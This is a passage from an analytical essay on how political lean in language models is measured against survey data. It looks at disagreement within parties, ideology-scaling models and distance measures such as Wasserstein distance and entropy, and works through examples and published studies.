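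The pattern held across the House of Representatives. Ahler and Broockman used 40 House votes and almost 240,000 survey responses from six years between 2008 and 2016. For each district, they worked out how an ideal delegate who always sided with the local majority would have voted. Most districts' median scores were near the centre, but the ideal delegates split into a liberal group and a conservative group, much as real members do. The researchers also checked every other way a member could have voted, and most of the less polarised voting records matched constituents' views less often than the member's actual record did.

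The paradox doesn't explain all of the polarisation, because real members, especially Republicans, were more polarised than the ideal delegates. Democrats voted with their district's majority 69 percent of the time and Republicans only 52 percent. Ideological distance was usually a poor guide to issue agreement, but the two were fairly closely related in a few cases, with a correlation of 0.75 for one party in one year. An extreme score can therefore sometimes be a sign that a politician disagrees with their district on the issues.

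Ahler and Broockman also tested whether people prefer politicians who share their views on specific issues or politicians with a similar ideology score. In January 2014, 1,240 people answered 27 yes-or-no questions, and 513 of them came back two months later to choose between imaginary politicians. In one experiment, 132 people chose between a politician who agreed with them on four issues but had a dissimilar score and one who had a similar score but disagreed with them on all four. About 67 percent preferred the politician who agreed with them. Another group was shown where both politicians stood on a left-right line, and even fewer people in that group chose the one with the similar score (29 percent).

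This is decent evidence that people care more about issues than about overall ideology, although the choice was a lopsided one between complete agreement and complete disagreement. A third of people chose a politician who contradicted all four of their earlier answers, which suggests a fair amount of noise in the answers, the choices or both.

### What this means for claims about models

The objection most weakens the claim that a model is "more liberal than Democrats", though the claim can still be true in a limited sense. Broockman accepts ideology scores for comparing how likely groups are to support liberal policies, whatever those policies are, so a researcher can fairly report that a model gives liberal answers more often than the average Democrat. This doesn't mean that the model's positions are extreme or that most Democrats disagree with them. To show either, the researcher has to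 examine each question separately, preferably with more than two answer options.

It also weakens the claim that a model "has opinions like a Democrat's", at least when the evidence is a party average. The all-liberal model agrees with the Democratic majority on every question, but no individual Democrat gives the same set of answers. The retrained model matches the party's average score while disagreeing with most Democrats on two questions. A score in the middle of the scale is no easier to interpret. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that models can look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics offset one another.

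A model can still be closer to Democrats than to Republicans when neither party's average describes any of its members. Suppose the invented Democrats are compared with five Republicans who are each liberal on two questions and conservative on three, with the liberal questions again rotating from person to person. The all-liberal model agrees with 60 percent of the Democrats' individual answers and 40 percent of the Republicans'. But if a researcher compares the model only with each party's majority answers, it agrees with Democrats on everything and Republicans on nothing, which greatly exaggerates a modest difference between the two groups of people.

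The analogy between models and legislators fails when agreement with the majority is used as a defence. A legislator who always votes with most constituents can say that doing so is part of the job. That defence doesn't work for a chatbot, which has users from both parties. If it gave the Democratic majority's answer to every question, that would be good evidence of political bias. The delegate paradox can therefore help to rebut the accusation that a model is extreme, but not the accusation that it takes sides.

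Members of Congress generally have to vote for or against a bill, but a model can also set out both sides or spread its probability over several answers. A model that gave the liberal answer to each question 60 percent of the time would have the same average score and answer distribution as the Democrats in the invented party, but it would agree with a randomly chosen member only 52 percent of the time.

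## How much members of one party disagree with one another

If 95 percent of Democrats gave the same answer to every question, almost any Democrat would resemble the party average, and Broockman's warning that the average may describe nobody would hardly matter. His surveys covered the whole public, but other surveys that separate the parties find plenty of disagreement within each. The amount varies by issue, and on several issues Republicans are more divided than Democrats.

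### How many partisans take the other side

More than a third of Republicans agree with most Democrats that abortion should usually be legal. In a Pew survey of 8,512 adults in January 2026, 36 percent of Republicans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026, *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*). Pew Research Center's *Views on abortion by party identification, 2026* reports that 63 percent of Republicans wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases, while Democrats favoured legal abortion by 84 to 15 percent. The figures for each party include people who lean toward it.

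Republicans split even more evenly over health insurance, though the figures are older. The Program for Public Consultation lists two differently worded polls from January 2020 on offering a government health plan as an alternative to private insurance. Pew ran one and KFF, a health policy organisation, ran the other.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (2026) | 84% | 36% |
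| Medication abortion should be legal in my state (2026) | 76% | 35% |
| Favour a government health plan as an option (Pew, 2020) | 86% | 53% |
| Favour a government health plan as an option (KFF, 2020) | 85% | 42% |

Democrats are fairly united on all four questions. Republicans have no majority position on medication abortion, since 43 percent want it illegal and 21 percent are not sure. Most Republicans sided with the Democrats on health insurance in one poll but not in the other.

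These shares also show how often two randomly chosen people would give opposite answers. On whether abortion should be legal, two Democrats would disagree about 25 percent of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.15) and two Republicans about 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.63), compared with about 58 percent for a Democrat and a Republican.

Democrats were just as divided in 2007, when 63 percent of them wanted abortion to be legal, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. The gap between the parties has since doubled from 24 to 48 points, almost entirely because Democrats came to agree with one another. A party average can therefore come to describe one party's members better without doing the same for the other's.

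Members of the same party also vary a lot in how they describe their own politics. In April 2026, Pew asked adults to place themselves on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative). Democrats averaged 3.6 and Republicans averaged 7.1, as Borelli (2026) reports in *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology*. But the most common answer among Democrats was the midpoint, 5, which 25 percent chose. Only 28 percent chose 3 or 4, the points nearest their average, and 12 percent placed themselves to the right of centre.

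The published shares imply a standard deviation of a little over 2 points within each party. If the two parties were equally large, party would account for roughly 40 percent of the variation in where partisans place themselves, and the other 60 percent would be among members of the same party. These self-placements are weaker evidence than answers on policy, because people may use the word "liberal" differently. But *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted people by their political values instead and found that roughly 15 percent of each party belonged in groups on the other side of centre.

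### Do answers on different issues go together?

A party could be divided on every issue and still consist of a few groups with predictable opinions. To find out whether it does, researchers check how well a person's answer on one issue predicts their answer on another. Philip Converse, who coined the term "constraint" for this predictability in 1964, found only weak correlations and concluded that most Americans' opinions didn't follow a liberal-conservative line. He thought sympathy or hostility towards a social group, such as black Americans, could still connect some of a person's opinions without making the person liberal or conservative in general.

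Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman (2008) studied how these correlations had changed since the 1970s. They distinguished "issue partisanship", the correlation between people's opinions and their party, from "issue alignment", the correlation between opinions on different issues. Issue alignment rose by about 0.02 per decade, and issue partisanship rose more than twice as fast, according to the abstract of an early version in Good Authority's *Partisanship, ideology, and issue attitudes* (2008). People were sorting themselves into the party that matched their views on particular issues much faster than they were adopting consistent sets of views.

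According to the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy later found that people's positions on different issues were also becoming more closely aligned with one another, so the older correlations may not hold for today's partisans.

A rising correlation across the whole public doesn't prove that members of each party have become more consistent, though, because party differences alone can produce one. Suppose that two issues both divide the parties as abortion does now, 84 to 36, and that the parties are equally large. Suppose also that, inside each party, a person's answer on one issue is unrelated to their answer on the other. Each issue then has a correlation of 0.49 with party, and the two issues have a correlation with each other of

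$$0.49 \times 0.49 \approx 0.24$$

Broockman's average correlation of 0.13 between issues is small enough that differences between the parties could account for all of it. If they do, someone who already knew a person's party would learn nothing more from the correlation about how that person's answers fit together.

### Are people in the middle centrists?

Many people give liberal answers to some questions and conservative answers to others, and political scientists disagree about why. Someone who opposes both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and lowering it to $5 gives one conservative answer and one liberal answer, but holds a consistent, moderate view. Someone who wants open borders and a total ban on abortion would get a similar score, and so might someone who clicked at random.

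In *Moderates* (2023), Fowler, Hill and colleagues tried to distinguish types of survey respondents by their combinations of answers. For example, three yes-or-no questions can be ordered so that the conservative answer is least popular on the first and most popular on the last. If people's opinions all lie on one left-right line and nobody makes mistakes, only four of the eight possible combinations can occur: all liberal, conservative on the last question only, conservative on the last two, and all conservative. A person who is conservative only on the first question doesn't fit on the line.

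Real answers contain mistakes, so the researchers used probabilities. Their method is a mixture model, which assumes that the respondents are a blend of several types and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. The chance that person i answers "yes" to question j is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ideologue:}&\quad \Lambda(\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j))\\
\text{Non-ideologue:}&\quad \lambda_j\\
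\text{Inattentive:}&\quad 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

An ideologue here is anyone, including a moderate, whose answers can be described by a position, x, on the left-right line. An ideologue's chance of saying "yes" to a question depends on x and on two properties of the question. The cutpoint, α, is the position at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the question separates the two sides. Λ is an S-shaped function that turns these values into a probability between 0 and 1. Non-ideologues have real opinions that don't fit the line, and they all have the same chance, λ, of saying "yes" to a given question. Inattentive people are equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to any question.

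Fowler and colleagues applied the model to 285,485 respondents from surveys between 2010 and 2018. It classified 72.8 percent as ideologues, 20.7 percent as non-ideologues and 6.5 percent as inattentive. For people with scores near the average, the estimated chance of being an ideologue was usually above one half, and most of the others were non-ideologues. The researchers concluded that many people with mixed answers are true centrists, although by their estimates a large minority are not.

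They also divided the ideologues into thirds by their position on the line. These are the shares of each group who gave the conservative answer to some of the questions in the 2016 to 2018 surveys:

| Conservative answer | Liberal third | Moderate third | Conservative third | Non-ideologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support "three strikes" prison sentences | 72% | 87% | 95% | 94% |
| Ban late-term abortion | 31% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
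| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 4% | 48% | 94% | 57% |
| Oppose raising the minimum wage | 4% | 20% | 74% | 19% |

Most of the liberal third took the conservative side on prison sentences, so even people who fit the left-right line well gave some conservative answers. The moderate third split almost evenly on repealing the Affordable Care Act, so knowing that someone was a moderate would help little in guessing their answer.

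The researchers checked their classification against questions about the minimum wage. Moderate ideologues were more likely than the other groups to reject both abolishing it and raising it to $15, as real centrists would. On a separate set of questions, moderate ideologues also chose fewer extreme answers than liberals and conservatives did, which contradicts Broockman's earlier result. But the researchers counted an answer as extreme if fewer than 35 percent of people chose it, and an unpopular answer isn't necessarily far from the political centre.

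### A line against a point

In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the model classifies people as ideologues too easily. It allows for many kinds of ideologues, who can be anywhere on the line, but effectively only one kind of non-ideologue, because all non-ideologues share one set of probabilities. The model then assigns people largely according to whether their opinions are closer to the line or to the single point that represents non-ideologues.

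For example, a survey might have ten economic and ten social questions. Libertarians usually give conservative answers on economics and liberal answers on social issues, while populists do the opposite. Suppose the model's non-ideologue probabilities are set to fit libertarians, with a 90 percent chance of each typical libertarian answer. A perfectly typical libertarian's 20 answers then have a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, compared with 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion, for a perfectly typical populist's.

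If someone in the middle of the line has a 50 percent chance of each answer, the populist's answers have a probability of about one in a million there. This is a terrible fit, but it is still nearly 100 trillion times better than the fit with the libertarians. The model therefore has a strong reason to treat the populist as a moderate ideologue, though the populist isn't moderate on anything. (In this simple example the inattentive type fits equally well. On real surveys, some answers are popular with nearly everyone in the middle, which gives the line an advantage over coin-tossing.)

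Broockman and Lauderdale tested this with invented respondents whose true opinions they knew. They created three populations of 5,000 people who each answered 75 questions, five on each of 15 issues. In one population, people's opinions on different issues were unrelated. In another, ideology determined half of the variation in opinions on each issue, and in the third it determined all of it. The model classified about three quarters of the people with unrelated opinions as ideologues. It also labelled about twice as many people "moderates" in that population as in either of the others, although all three had the same share of moderate opinions on each issue.

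Another test used simulated datasets with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys, but with every respondent generated in the same way, without separate types. The model still labeled about the same share of respondents ideologues as it had in the real data. This result is the most damaging to the 73 percent figure, because it shows that the model can label many respondents ideologues when no separate group of ideologues exists.

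These simulations don't show how many real people are non-ideologues. On that question, Broockman and Lauderdale cite studies in which a single ideological dimension explains only about 25 to 30 percent of the variance in people's opinions. These are shares of variance, so they aren't directly comparable with the 73 percent, which is a share of people. A person's answers can fit the left-right line better than the two alternatives even if the line explains little about those answers.

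Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their model classifies people as ideologues whenever their answers fit the line better than the alternatives. They also tried a version with two dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and it classified even more people as ideologues. They take this as a sign that public opinion is more organised than the original results suggest. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that the second dimension lets the model place ideologues anywhere on a plane, while it still has only a single point for non-ideologues.

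Broockman and Lauderdale's criticism of the estimated shares is sound, but it doesn't rule out that many people in the middle are real centrists, and the minimum-wage result suggests that some are. To settle the matter, Broockman and Lauderdale recommend surveys that offer several options on each issue and interview people more than once, as Broockman's earlier ones did, but that cover more issues.

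For someone reading a party average, the dispute matters because it determines whether separate percentages are enough to reconstruct individual members. Suppose that 80, 60 and 30 percent of a party give the liberal answer to three questions:

| Combination of answers | If everyone is on one line | If the answers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on all three | 30% | 14% |
| Liberal on the first two only | 30% | 34% |
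| Liberal on the first only | 20% | 22% |
| Conservative on all three | 20% | 6% |
| Any other combination | 0% | 24% |

If everyone were on one line and answered without error, the three percentages would be enough to work out exactly how many members held each combination of opinions, and a model's score would be a good guide to which members it resembled. If many partisans don't fit on the line, as Broockman and Lauderdale think, parties with very different mixes of opinions could produce the same percentages. Neither paper estimates the types separately for Democrats and Republicans, so the share of Democrats who fit the line remains uncertain.

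### Predicting one person's answers

Another way to measure variety within a group is to see how well group membership predicts what a person thinks. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, did this with the individual respondents behind OpinionQA. They first compared pairs of people who shared demographic traits such as age, sex, race, education and income. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

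$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

p_o is the share of questions on which two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The pairs had kappas of about 0.4 to 0.5. If chance agreement were 50 percent, they would give the same answer to about 70 to 75 percent of questions. The researchers conclude that demographics aren't enough to model an individual. This is plausible, but they don't give kappas for pairs with different demographics, so we can't tell how much shared traits increase agreement.

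They then had text-davinci-003, the tuned OpenAI model from the OpinionQA study, predict individual people's answers. With no information about the person, it chose the right option 43 percent of the time. Adding the person's demographics, party and ideology raised this to 47 percent, and adding the eight most relevant of their other answers raised it to 54 percent. With the eight answers alone it was right 52 percent of the time, so they were more useful than demographics, party and ideology combined.

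The results differed for political questions. On Pew's survey of political views, adding a person's demographics, party and ideology raised accuracy from 41 to 51 percent, and adding the person's other answers raised it by only one more point. On guns, the same two steps raised accuracy from 40 to 51 percent and then to 63 percent. So party and similar traits may predict political answers reasonably well even when they predict little about a person's other opinions. These figures also depend on how well an old model used the information, and a better model might get more out of a person's party.

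Hwang and colleagues counted two people as having similar opinions if they gave the same answer to at least 70 percent of the questions both had answered. Around 80 percent of the pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies, which seems to suggest that ideology has little to do with opinions.

But most pairs of people have different ideologies anyway. If there were five equally common ideologies, two people chosen at random would differ 80 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues based ideology on each person's party and self-described ideology, but they don't explain how they combined or coded the two. If they required both to match, a liberal Democrat and a very liberal Democrat would count as having different ideologies. Their appendix does give the share of all pairs with the same ideology, which is the comparison needed here:

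| Topic | All pairs with the same ideology | Like-minded pairs with the same ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Political views | 16.7% | 40% |
| Global attitudes | 16.8% | 33% |
| Race | 16.3% | 30% |
| Guns | 16.1% | 19% |
| Privacy | 16.1% | 17% |

Among like-minded pairs, 80 percent differ in ideology, which is close to what chance would produce, since about 84 percent of all pairs differ. Pairs with similar political views were 2.4 times as likely to share an ideology as pairs in general, but sharing an ideology made almost no difference to views on privacy. The 80 percent figure is therefore not good evidence that ideology is a poor guide to political opinions.

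### Party still predicts opinions on average

Party and ideology predict a person's average answer across issues much better than their answer on any one issue. *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which 508 Americans placed themselves on a 100-point scale from liberal to conservative and rated how strongly they agreed with ten policy statements. Self-placement explained 61 percent of the variation in people's average answers. The party groups also fell in the expected order, with leaners between strong partisans and independents, so including leaners should pull a party's average towards the centre.

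Republicans looked less conservative when they answered questions about policy. On the study's best-fitting line, someone 40 points left of centre has a predicted average policy score about 29 points to the left, while someone 40 points right of centre has a predicted score only about 13 points to the right. On abortion, wealth inequality, help for the poor and several other issues, liberals gave similar answers while conservatives' answers varied widely. This fits the Pew figures on abortion and suggests that an average may describe Republicans less well than Democrats on these issues.

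In the study, 7 of 231 Republicans and 10 of 392 Democrats, about 3 percent of each party, placed themselves on the other party's side of the scale. It is unclear who these figures cover, because the two groups total 623 people and the main survey had only 508. In Pew's larger national survey, the shares were higher, at about 8 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats.

A later draft, also called *A Political Spectrograph* (2026), looks at how people placed themselves on 13 issues. Those who put themselves in the middle overall varied more from issue to issue than committed liberals, and the most conservative people varied about as much as those in the middle. People near the ends of a scale have less room to vary, but the draft estimates that this explains only about half of the pattern. The result favours Broockman and Lauderdale's view of people in the middle, although the sample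 came from a website that recruits survey-takers and may not represent the public.

The 61 percent figure is compatible with a lot of disagreement on individual issues, because averaging ten answers cancels out much of what is particular to each one. Suppose self-placement correlates at 0.45 with each answer, and the answers correlate at 0.25 with one another. Self-placement would then explain about 62 percent of the variation in people's averages, but only about 20 percent of the variation in their answers to any one question.

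## Whether disagreement inside a party changes which party a model seems closest to

Disagreement within the parties matters even for the modest claim that a model is "closer to Democrats than to Republicans", because a model can be closer to one party's average but closer to the other party's members. This happens only under particular conditions, which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

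### Distance from the average and distance from the members

Suppose a question has seven answer options, from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative), and a model always answers 4. Half of the Democrats answer 2 and half answer 5. Half of the Republicans answer 4 and half answer 6. The Democratic mean is 3.5 and the Republican mean is 5, so the model is half a point from the average Democrat and one point from the average Republican.

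A member-by-member comparison averages the model's distance from each member of a party. The model is two points from half of the Democrats and one point from the other half, an average of 1.5 points. It gives the same answer as half of the Republicans and is two points from the rest, an average of 1.0. By this measure, the model is closer to Republicans.

The Democrats at 2 and the Democrats at 5 are on opposite sides of the model. If a researcher averages their answers before measuring the distance to the model, their differences from the model partly cancel out, and the party looks closer to the model than any of its members are.

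Squared distances show exactly how much the average hides. Let m be the model's answer, x_i the answer of party member i, w_i that member's survey weight (the party's weights add up to 1) and μ the party's mean. Then

$$\sum_i w_i (m-x_i)^2 = (m-\mu)^2 + 2(m-\mu)\sum_i w_i(\mu-x_i) + \sum_i w_i (\mu-x_i)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because the members' deviations from their own mean cancel. What remains is

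$$\text{average squared distance to members} = \text{squared distance to the mean} + \text{variance}$$

The variance is the members' average squared distance from their own mean, so it measures how much they disagree. In the example:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 3.5 | 5 |
| Model's distance from the mean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model's average distance from members | 1.5 | 1.0 |
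| Squared distance from the mean | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Average squared distance from members | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The Democrats' larger variance more than makes up for the model's being closer to their mean.

### When the order can reverse

If the two parties are equally divided, the formula adds the same amount to both distances, so the same party stays closer. The order reverses only if the party whose mean is closer to the model has the larger variance, and the difference between the variances exceeds the difference between the model's squared distances from the two means.

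This can be turned into a position on the scale. By means, the dividing line between "closer to Democrats" and "closer to Republicans" is halfway between the two averages. By members' squared distances, it is at

$$m^* = \frac{\mu_D+\mu_R}{2} - \frac{V_D - V_R}{2(\mu_R-\mu_D)}$$

where V is a party's variance. In the example the line moves from 4.25 to about 3.83, towards the more divided party. Only a model between those two points changes sides, and the model at 4 happens to be one. A model that answered 3 would be closer to Democrats either way.

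When the parties are far apart, disagreement inside a party hardly moves the dividing line between them. The party averages on Pew's 0-to-10 scale of self-described ideology are 3.5 points apart. Even if one party had a standard deviation of 2 and the other 2.5, the line would move by only about a third of a point, so a model well to the left would still be closer to Democrats.

Disagreement inside a party matters more when the two parties' averages are close together. Suppose Democrats average 3.0 on a five-point question and Republicans 3.2, with variances of 1.5 and 1.0. The answer at which a model is equally close to both parties is 3.1 if we measure distance to the party averages, but 1.85 if we use the average squared distance to each party's members. A model that answers 2 is then closer to the average Democrat but closer, by the second measure, to Republicans. Many survey questions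 barely divide the parties, and on those the comparison may mostly show which party is more united.

The variance in a party's answers is the same whichever model is being compared, so if one model is closer to the Democratic mean than another, it is also closer to Democrats' individual answers by average squared distance. When Graham and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4.1 a little extra training, the gap between the model's distances from the two parties changed. Under a squared measure, disagreement among Democrats could not have caused that change, because the model was compared with the same Democrats before and after. Disagreement within the parties makes it uncertain where "neutral" is, but it doesn't affect which of two models is further left.

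Yes-or-no questions are safer still if the model always gives the same answer. If that answer is yes, the model's average distance from a party's members is the share of them who answer no, which is also its distance from the party's mean. The two distances are also equal when a model picks the first or last option on a longer scale, because members' answers can then differ from the model's in only one direction, so the differences can't cancel out.

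Squaring the distances to the party means before averaging over questions can change which party a model seems closest to, even though it can't change the order on any single question. Suppose a model says yes to two questions. Democrats split 50–50 on both, while 90 percent of Republicans say yes to one and 20 percent to the other. The model disagrees with Democrats 50 percent of the time and with Republicans 45 percent of the time, so it is closer to Republican members. But squaring gives more weight to the 80-point gap with Republicans on the second question. The average squared distance is 0.25 for Democrats and 0.325 for Republicans, which makes the model seem closer to Democrats.

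### Measures that compare whole distributions

OpinionQA's score compares answer distributions using the Wasserstein distance, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses the same measure to compare models with public opinion in Asia.

When a model always gives one answer, the Wasserstein distance is identical to the member-by-member average. All of the model's probability starts on one option, so there is only one way to rearrange it: a portion has to travel to each member's answer. The cost is

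$$\mathcal{WD} = \sum_i w_i\,|m-x_i|$$

In the seven-point example, this gives distances of 1.5 steps for Democrats and 1.0 for Republicans, or similarities of 0.75 and 0.83 on OpinionQA's scale. So two researchers could report opposite leans for the same model, respondents and question without either making a mistake, if one used party means and the other used OpinionQA's measure.

Text-davinci-003 typically put nearly all of its probability on one option, so its OpinionQA scores are very nearly averages over individual people. Its small Democratic lean therefore didn't come from averaging away the disagreement within each party.

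Mean-based and distribution-based measures can also disagree on real data. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small tuned models 143 prompts from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The comparison used the squared difference from a country's average answer and KL divergence, which compares whole distributions and gives an especially large penalty when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give.

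The two measures had a correlation of 0.47 across all the tests, 0.83 for Mistral's model and 0.28 for Llama 3. When Llama 3 gave bare scores, Libovický compared its single most likely answers with answers drawn at random from its probabilities. The random draws were closer to the American average, with a squared difference of 0.073 instead of 0.098, but further from the American distribution, with a divergence of 2.99 instead of 1.71. These comparisons are with countries, not parties, but they show that a model's answers can be close to a population's average without resembling the population.

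A member-by-member average still doesn't show which opinions go together. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a model that supports both the tax rise and the stricter gun laws is, on average, 0.8 points per question from the members of either group. To tell the groups apart, a researcher has to look at the individual distances before averaging them. Six members of group A agree with the model on both questions and four on neither, while two members of group B agree with it on both and eight on only one.

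### Models that spread their answers

The discussion so far has covered a model that always gives the same answer. If a model's answers vary, comparing distributions can make it seem closer to a party simply because that party is divided.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that says yes half the time is 5 percentage points from a party in which 55% say yes and 40 points from one in which 90% do, even though its answers favor neither side. A model that always says yes is closer to the second party, at 10 points, than to the first, at 45.

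On abortion, 84 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans want it to be legal in all or most cases. A model that chose between the two sides at random would favor legal abortion half the time, putting it 34 points from the Democrats and 14 from the Republicans. By OpinionQA's measure it would lean Republican, because Republicans are closer to an even split.

Comparing the model with individual members avoids this problem on yes-or-no questions. A model that answers by coin toss would disagree with every person half the time, so it would be equally far from both parties. The two methods also give different results for a model with a slight liberal lean. If a model chose "legal" 55 percent of the time, its distribution would be closer to the Republicans' (19 points away, against 29 for the Democrats). But it would disagree with a randomly chosen Democrat about 47 percent of the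 time and with a randomly chosen Republican about 51 percent of the time. For someone who wants to know which side a model's answers favor, the member-by-member result is surely better.

Member-by-member comparison, however, favors a model that always takes the majority's side. A model that reproduced the Democrats' 84–16 split exactly would have a Wasserstein distance of zero from them, yet it would disagree with a random Democrat about 27 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a model that always said "legal." The method is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a model reflects the range of opinion in a party.

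### The case that similarity scores mostly measure evenness

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argued that this risk occurs in practice, and that the groups models seemed to represent best were often just those whose answers were spread most evenly.

They tested 43 models, including GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Meta's Llama, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Most of their work used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they used the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters. They compared these with the answers about 3.2 million people gave in 2019.

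To measure how evenly answers were spread, they used entropy, scaled so that 1 means every option is equally common and 0 means everyone gives the same answer:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Here k is the number of options and p_j is the share choosing option j. On the abortion question above, H is about 0.63 for Democrats and 0.94 for Republicans.

The entropy of people's answers varied a lot between questions. Americans are split almost evenly by sex, for example, but most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of a given model's answers varied much less. It depended mainly on the model's size, with bigger models giving more even answers.

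Much of this came from the letters labelling the options. All the models had a bias involving the letter "A", and it was especially strong in the smaller ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favoured "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common opening word, small models favoured "I" instead.

They removed the effect of option order by asking each question with the options in every possible order and averaging the results. For the longest questions and OpenAI's models, they used a large sample of orders instead. The base models' answers were then split almost perfectly evenly among the options on every question, whatever the size of the model. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it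 was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The researchers also had models fill in whole questionnaires, with each answer depending on the earlier ones. A simple classifier could tell these artificial respondents from real ones more than 90 percent of the time. So the models matched neither the share of people who gave each answer nor the combinations of answers that people gave.

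Because the models' answers were spread so evenly across the options, the models looked most similar to the census groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship on the roughly 1,500 opinion questions behind OpinionQA, using OpinionQA's own similarity score and its 60 groups. The census result alone would be a weak objection to political comparisons, because a model has no sex or income to report and an even spread is therefore a reasonable response.

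Disagreement within groups accounts for some of what Santurkar and colleagues reported. They found that base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Within their income, ideological and religious categories, these groups had the most evenly spread answers. The models poorly represented widowed people and those over 65, whose answers were the least evenly spread in their categories.

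For base models I find this explanation convincing, since a model that answers every question almost evenly has shown no political opinion. It works less well for tuned models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the apparent shift of tuned models towards liberals could be another product of ordering biases, but text-davinci-003 stayed closer to Democrats when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options. Llama 2 70B Chat and two tuned versions of Llama 3 also didn't fit the pattern when the options were in their original order, because their similarity to a group was unrelated to how evenly its members answered. Their initial training had used the most computing power of the models tested, so they were arguably the best guide to later models.

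### Newer models usually settle on one answer

The tuned models that people use now tend to repeat themselves. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Answers that differ from the model's most common one | Questions with the same answer every time | Average similarity to respondents |
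|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 77% | 0.705 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6% | 73% | 0.746 |
| Mistral Large | 7% | 66% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 54% | 0.607 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 25% | 15% | 0.632 |

DeepSeek V4's answers varied the most, but it still gave its most common answer to a question about three quarters of the time. Many of the questions have 11 options, so a model's answer can shift between 7 and 8 without an important change in position.

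Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found something similar on OpinionQA questions. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of various Americans and had it answer as those people, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57 percent of the pairings, it gave the same answer all 50 times.

They also traced part of this to the extra training that turns a base model into a tuned one. They asked models to pick options at random in stated proportions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and measured the error as the share of each model's output that would have to change to match. The error averaged 19 to 20 percent for the base versions of three small models and 34 to 54 percent for the tuned versions. In another family of models, whose developers had released a version from every stage of training, the error grew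 at each stage after the base model. The base models already weren't good at the task, and tuning made them worse at it.

A model that repeats one answer may still have information about how opinion is divided. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a 70–30 split instead of giving answers in that proportion, it described the split correctly. But an audit that asks for the model's own answer will usually get a single choice.

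Models like these are biased towards united groups instead of divided ones, because a model that gives one answer can match a group that mostly agrees but not one that splits evenly. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports this pattern for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older tuned model from OpenAI. The more people's answers to a question varied, the worse the model matched them, and on the most divisive questions its answers differed significantly from those of nearly every subgroup. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the answers of groups of people. Tuning improved the predictions where people mostly agreed and made them worse where people were divided. Predicting a group's answers is a different task from giving one's own, so this result is only indirect evidence about political lean.

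On the abortion question, a model that always says "legal" disagrees with 16 percent of Democrats, and one that always says "illegal" disagrees with 36 percent of Republicans, ignoring the few who gave no answer. The first model looks closer to the party it sides with than the second does because Republicans disagree more among themselves. But the gap between a model's similarity to one party and its similarity to the other is 48 points in both cases. When a model always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question, disagreement within a party affects how similar the model looks to that party, but not the size of this gap.

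Models that consistently choose the middle option are harder to match to a party. Wightman and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest similarity scores of the ten models, often did this. On a five-option question, the middle is at most two steps from anyone's answer, so a model can score fairly well by choosing it without sharing many people's opinions. The researchers concluded that people's own tendency to choose or avoid extreme options didn't explain their main results, though it could have contributed to them, particularly for these two models.

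A change of measure is most likely to change which party a model seems closest to when the model is in the middle. The two party averages are often on either side of it, near enough that a modest difference in the parties' variances can change the result. It would be sensible to describe such a model as between the parties and to give little weight to which one came out slightly closer.

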